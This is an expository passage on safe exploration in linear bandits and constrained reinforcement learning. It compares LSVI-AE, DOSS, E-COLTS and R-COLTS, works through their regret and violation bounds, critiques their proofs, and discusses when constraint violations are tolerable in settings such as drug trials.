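One reason to accept this is that an action with positive slack can be hard to find even when a harmless option is obvious. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) gives the example of a drug whose side effects a second drug has to offset, so the limit on their combined side effects is zero. Giving neither drug produces no side effects and meets this limit exactly. This baseline is therefore safe but has no slack, and algorithms such as OPLB and S-COLTS can't explore from it.

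### Optimism about cost

A learner can instead judge cost optimistically, by the lowest value consistent with the data, just as earlier algorithms judge reward by the highest. In the first table, where the limit was 0.5, a pessimistic learner had to exclude action C because its cost was 0.45 ± 0.10. An optimistic learner plays C, because its cost could be as low as 0.35 and its optimistic reward is the highest. If the true cost is 0.55, each trial exceeds the limit by 0.05, but the trials also narrow the error bar until the learner can rule C out.

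*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) applies this idea to linear MDPs with a per-step limit, using an algorithm called LSVI-AE (Least-Squares Value Iteration with Aggressive Exploration). The algorithm assumes that every state has a safe action, but the learner doesn't know which one. It never has to blend actions, so the action set doesn't need to be star-convex. For example, it can handle a car that can pass an obstacle only on the left or the right.

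In each episode $k$, the learner computes an optimistic score $Q_h(s,a)$ for future reward, as LSVI-UCB does, and the lowest plausible cost $\underline{c}_h(s,a)$, which is the estimate minus its error bar. It then plays the action that maximises

$$Q_h(s,a) - Z_h\,\big[\underline{c}_h(s,a) - \tau\big]_+ .$$

An action carries a penalty only if even its lowest plausible cost is above the limit. After the episode, the learner updates the weight of the penalty at each step:

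$$Z_h \leftarrow \max\big\{Z_h + [c_h(s_h,a_h) - \tau]_+,\; k\big\}.$$

Violations raise the weight, but the minimum of $k$ has a larger effect. An action can exceed the limit by at most 1 in this model, so the weight is 1 in the first episode and between $k-1$ and $k$ in each later episode $k$. It therefore depends almost entirely on the number of episodes.

### The case for exploring boldly at the start

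Wei and colleagues argue that a learner without a known safe action has to try possibly unsafe actions early, because it can't find a safe policy otherwise. What it learns from these actions makes the many later episodes safer.

Suppose an action's error bar after $n$ trials is $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the action exceeds the limit by 0.2, its lowest plausible cost is certain to be above the limit after 100 trials. By then, the violations total 20. The growing weight then makes the action unattractive. By episode 1,000 of a run with three-step episodes, the penalty for a plausible excess of just over 0.003 is larger than the highest possible reward for a whole episode.

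Small excesses take much longer to detect. If an action is 0.02 above the limit, the learner can try it 10,000 times before ruling it out, for a total violation of 200. If the action is only 0.002 above the limit, the learner can try it a million times, for a total violation of 2,000. The worst total over $K$ episodes in this example is $2\sqrt{K}$, and it comes from an action that is only slightly unsafe.

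This supports bold exploration when no baseline is available. It doesn't show that bold exploration is safer than starting from a baseline, since algorithms such as SLUCB-QVI, which start from one, have no violations early or late.

### What LSVI-AE guarantees

Up to logarithms, regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K}.$$

This bound has the same order as LSVI-UCB's and doesn't have the extra factor for slack, 21 in an earlier example, that appears in SLUCB-QVI's bound. But the regret here isn't cut off at zero in each episode, so high-reward unsafe episodes can offset low-reward ones.

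The proof of the violation bound uses the fact that every state has a safe action, which carries no penalty as long as the error bars are right. Scores lie between 0 and $H$, so the learner never plays an action whose lowest plausible excess is more than about $H/k$. Over the whole run, these excesses add up to at most about $2H^2\log K$. The true cost can be up to two error bars above the lowest plausible cost, which accounts for the rest of the violation.

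Wei and colleagues give the total as $H\sqrt{dK}$ for linear costs, but their proof gives $Hd\sqrt{K}$, because their error bar already contains a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ and adding up the error bars contributes another. With five features, the corrected bound is about 2.2 times as large.

Costs can also be non-linear, as when a drug's side effects rise steeply above a certain dose. The learner then fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts similar costs for similar states and actions, with an error bar for each prediction. The violation bound becomes $H\gamma_K\sqrt{K}$, where $\gamma_K$ measures how much the learner could find out about the cost function from $K$ observations. For linear costs, $\gamma_K$ is about $d\log K$, which agrees with the corrected bound. In a run of 10,000 episodes, the bound is informative only if $\gamma_K$ is below about 100. Rewards and transitions must still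 be linear in the features.

The regret proof has a gap similar to the one in the original proof for SLUCB-QVI, because a small change in the estimated costs can again make a state's value jump. The proof assumes that similar estimates always lead to actions with similar features, which isn't true in general. For linear costs, a likely repair is to use the penalised score as the state's value, because the maximum of several scores changes only slightly when the scores do. The violation bound doesn't depend on the flawed step, as long as the scores stay between 0 and $H$.

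### Why violations must not cancel

Suppose a learner is 1 above the limit in every other episode and 1 below it in the rest. After 100 episodes, its net violation is zero, although it exceeded the limit 50 times. Wei and colleagues use this example to explain why LSVI-AE counts only the overshoots.

Many algorithms for cumulative limits, such as OptPess-PrimalDual, update their penalty weight with the net cost instead, so safe steps can lower the weight as far as zero. The paper's experiment compared LSVI-AE with LSVI-Primal, a version of LSVI that uses this kind of rule, and with ordinary LSVI, which ignores costs. It ran for 1,000 episodes of 15 steps each on the same kind of 100-square Frozen Lake as the SLUCB-QVI experiment. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 6, and every other step earned 0.01. The cost of a dangerous action was 1 above the limit, and the cost of a safe one was 1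 below it.

LSVI-AE earned about as much reward as ordinary LSVI, with far lower violation. After 500 episodes, its map of visited squares showed that it had learned to avoid unsafe actions and found the best route. LSVI-Primal learned little and had only somewhat less violation than ordinary LSVI. The costs in this test almost guarantee such a result, because each safe move cancels one dangerous move. At any step, LSVI-Primal's weight can keep returning to zero even if the agent takes a dangerous action in almost half of the episodes.

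The experiment therefore illustrates the problem with cancellation well, but it shows little about how LSVI-AE compares with a cautious learner, because it didn't include one. It doesn't test the theorem either, because the total violation could never exceed 15,000, while $Hd\sqrt{K}$ is about 190,000 with one feature for each of the 400 pairs of square and action.

### DOSS: double optimism in bandits

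DOSS (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection), the algorithm in the 2024 paper by Gangrade and colleagues, has no penalty. In each round, it chooses an action from all those that could still be safe given the data, the same way ROFUL chooses its tentative action. DOSS has no baseline to shorten the action towards, so it plays it unchanged.

It assumes only that a safe action exists, even one with no slack. With high probability, the best safe action is among those it considers. The chosen action's reward is therefore at most about one error bar below that of the best safe action, and the action exceeds the limit by at most about one error bar. Both regret and violation are of order $d\sqrt{T}$.

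If the limits and the action set have flat sides, regret can grow much more slowly. The best safe action then lies at a corner where several limits meet. DOSS can't locate the corner exactly, but it eventually identifies which limits form it. After that, its optimistic choices fall slightly beyond the corner, where the reward is at least as high as the best safe reward, so its regret stops growing but small violations continue.

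This gives a regret bound of order $d^2\log^2 T/\Gamma$, where $\Gamma$ measures how clearly the right corner differs from the alternatives. The proof also assumes that the limits at the best corner are independent, which rules out duplicate limits, for example. Ignoring constants, with $d = 5$ and $\Gamma = 0.1$, this bound is lower than $d\sqrt{T}$ only after about 400 million rounds.

The simulations were more encouraging. Gangrade and colleagues ran DOSS 30 times for 10,000 rounds on a two-dimensional problem with one unknown limit. Regret was close to zero in most runs and rose to about 100 in a few. DOSS usually aimed for a wrong corner in far less than 1% of rounds. Violations of more than 0.05 almost stopped after about 5,000 rounds. This is consistent with another result in the paper, which shows that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the total violation from rounds that exceed the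 limit by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $d^2\log^2 T/\varepsilon$. The learner doesn't need $\varepsilon$ as an input.

The main obstacle is computation, because finding the optimistic action exactly is intractable. A simplified version solves $(2d)^{m+1}$ convex problems per round for $d$ dimensions and $m$ unknown limits, and its basic regret and violation bounds are larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. The simulation needed only 16 problems per round, but nine dimensions and nine limits would require about 3.6 trillion.

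### E-COLTS and R-COLTS

Gangrade and Saligrama replace this search with random sampling. Like S-COLTS, their algorithms E-COLTS and R-COLTS choose an action from randomly altered estimates, but they play it without first moving it towards a baseline.

The algorithms differ in what they do when no action meets the altered limits. E-COLTS (E for "exploratory") plays the next action from a fixed list that covers every direction. It also returns to this list regularly so that its error bars shrink in every direction. Its proof assumes a convex action set and at least one action with positive slack, but the learner doesn't have to know which action that is.

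Its regret bound automatically uses whichever strictly safe action gives the lowest value. In the earlier comparison of medical baselines, E-COLTS would get a factor $1 + \text{gap}/\text{slack}$ of at most 2.0 without anyone specifying the standard treatment.

This adds a second term to the bound, which grows with the fourth power of $1/\text{slack}$. For five dimensions and a slack of 0.2, the term is about 78,000, leaving out constants and a factor for the shape of the action set. With nine dimensions, nine limits and $\delta = 0.1$, the theory also requires about 156,000 rounds of exploration using the fixed list of actions in a run of a million, and the learner doesn't check these actions for safety. Gangrade and Saligrama expect that most of this exploration is unnecessary in practice, but they have no proof.

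R-COLTS (R for "resampling") draws many sets of altered estimates in each round, finds the best action for each set, and plays the one with the highest estimated reward. The coupled noise gives every draw at least a one-in-four chance of being useful, meaning that the best safe action meets the altered limits and looks at least as good as it really is. At round 50,000 with $\delta = 0.1$, R-COLTS makes 100 draws, and the chance that none of them is useful is less than one in a trillion. It therefore achieves the optimism of DOSS by solving 100 ordinary optimisation problems.

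| Algorithm | Assumes | Regret | Violation | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | A safe action exists | $d\sqrt{T}$ | $d\sqrt{T}$ | Intractable, or $(2d)^{m+1}$ convex problems if simplified |
| E-COLTS | An action with positive slack exists | $(1+\text{gap}/\text{slack})\sqrt{d^3T} + d^3/\text{slack}^4$ | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | At most one linear program |
| R-COLTS | A safe action exists | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | About $4\log(t^2/\delta)$ linear programs |

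(The bounds leave out constants and logarithms. The linear programs assume an action set with flat sides.)

Gangrade and Saligrama tested both ideas on the nine-dimensional problem they had used for S-COLTS, with 100 runs of 50,000 rounds each. Doing nothing was always safe there, so E-COLTS needed no forced exploration and was the same as R-COLTS with a single draw. Its median regret was about 600, and its median violation was roughly 3,300. That is about 0.07 per round, or about a quarter of the limit of 0.27. S-COLTS had no violations on the same problem. One or two extra draws per round lowered regret considerably and raised violation slightly.

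### Does violation have to grow like √T?

Wei and colleagues state a lower bound of order $\sqrt{HK}$ on violation for any algorithm. This doesn't rule out FAST's constant violation, because a lower bound of this kind only shows that some problems are hard. Its proof also has a flaw.

In the paper's hard problem, each state on the way through the episode has $2^{d-1}$ actions. One costs exactly the limit, and the others exceed it by 1. The proof is based on how long the learner needs to identify the safe action from the transitions, whose probabilities hardly differ between actions. But the learner also sees the costs. With $d = 4$, $H = 3$ and no noise in the cost readings, it can try all eight actions in each of the three states and find the safe ones after at most 21 violations, however long the run. The problem's costs also aren't linear, so it couldn't show that the bound for linear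 costs is the best possible.

The lower bound by Gangrade and colleagues is more reliable, but it is a different result. For every algorithm, there is a problem in which *the larger of* regret and violation is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$. For example, a learner chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1, earns $a$ and incurs a cost of $\gamma a$, with a limit of 0.25. Over 10,000 rounds with noise of scale 1, the learner can't reliably tell $\gamma = 0.505$ from $\gamma = 0.495$. The best safe action is about 0.495 when $\gamma = 0.505$ and about 0.505 when $\gamma = 0.495$.

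If the learner always plays 0.495, it never breaks the limit, but its regret is about 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.495. If it always plays 0.505, it has almost no regret, but its violation is about 50 when $\gamma$ is 0.505. It has to accept either regret or violation, and a cautious learner can accept only regret. In *Safely Optimal*, Das, Azize and Basu find a related difficulty in bandits with separate actions, where identifying the best safe policy exactly is statistically unstable.

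This lower bound therefore holds even with a positive safety margin. In the example, playing 0 has zero cost and a slack of 0.25. FAST satisfies the bound because its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ after its search, while DOSS can satisfy it by violating the constraint.

Gangrade and colleagues bound FAST's violation by about $d^3/M$, where $M$ is the largest slack. This bound is constant for a given problem, but no single constant holds for every problem, because $M$ can be arbitrarily small. With five dimensions and a million rounds, the search could take the whole run once $M$ falls to about 0.011. The violation bound is then about 11,000, which is $\sqrt{d^3T}$, the same as for R-COLTS.

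If $M$ is zero, violation alone may have to grow like $\sqrt{T}$. Suppose the cost $\gamma a$ in the example must be exactly 0.25, so that 0.25 is both the upper and the lower limit. Any error in locating the safe action is then a violation. After $t$ rounds, the learner knows $\gamma$ only to within about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and errors of that size add up to about $2\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. R-COLTS and DOSS still have guarantees for such a problem, but FAST may never finish its search.

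### Whether to call these algorithms safe

The case for tolerating small violations is that many limits don't sharply separate safe actions from harmful ones. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), an earlier version of the DOSS paper, points out that a patient's health usually changes gradually as a side effect worsens. Engineers also build wide safety margins into components. And because the limit applies to expected cost, some patients will suffer harmful side effects even if every treatment respects the limit.

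Suppose the cost is the probability of nausea, the limit is 5%, and a million patients receive treatment. A learner that always respects the limit allows up to 50,000 expected cases. A total violation of 1,000 raises this maximum to 51,000. If the nausea is treatable, this 2% increase may be acceptable for finding a better drug when no baseline is available.

If the side effect were fatal, the same total could mean 1,000 additional deaths, and the patients who died would get no benefit from the system's later improvement. Chen and colleagues write that "occasional large violations are fine for the long-run operation of a system", which may be true for a website but not for these patients.

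An irreversible event can also end the run. The bounds assume that the learner can apply what it learned from a mistake in the next round, but it can't if the mistake destroyed the machine it was controlling. The risk is greatest at the start. In LSVI-AE's first episode, no action carries a penalty, because without data every action could be safe, so nothing steers the learner away from the most dangerous one. LSVI-AE can't guarantee that a self-driving car will avoid dangerous manoeuvres at all times, a requirement that Wei and colleagues mention.

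A designer can treat the two kinds of harm differently. DOSS enforces known limits exactly from the first round and learns only the unknown ones. In a drug trial, a known limit might be a maximum dose based on animal tests. If doses below that maximum can cause only treatable side effects, a learner that sometimes exceeds the unknown limits may be acceptable. If some of those doses could still be fatal, the trial needs a baseline treatment that doctors know to be safe.
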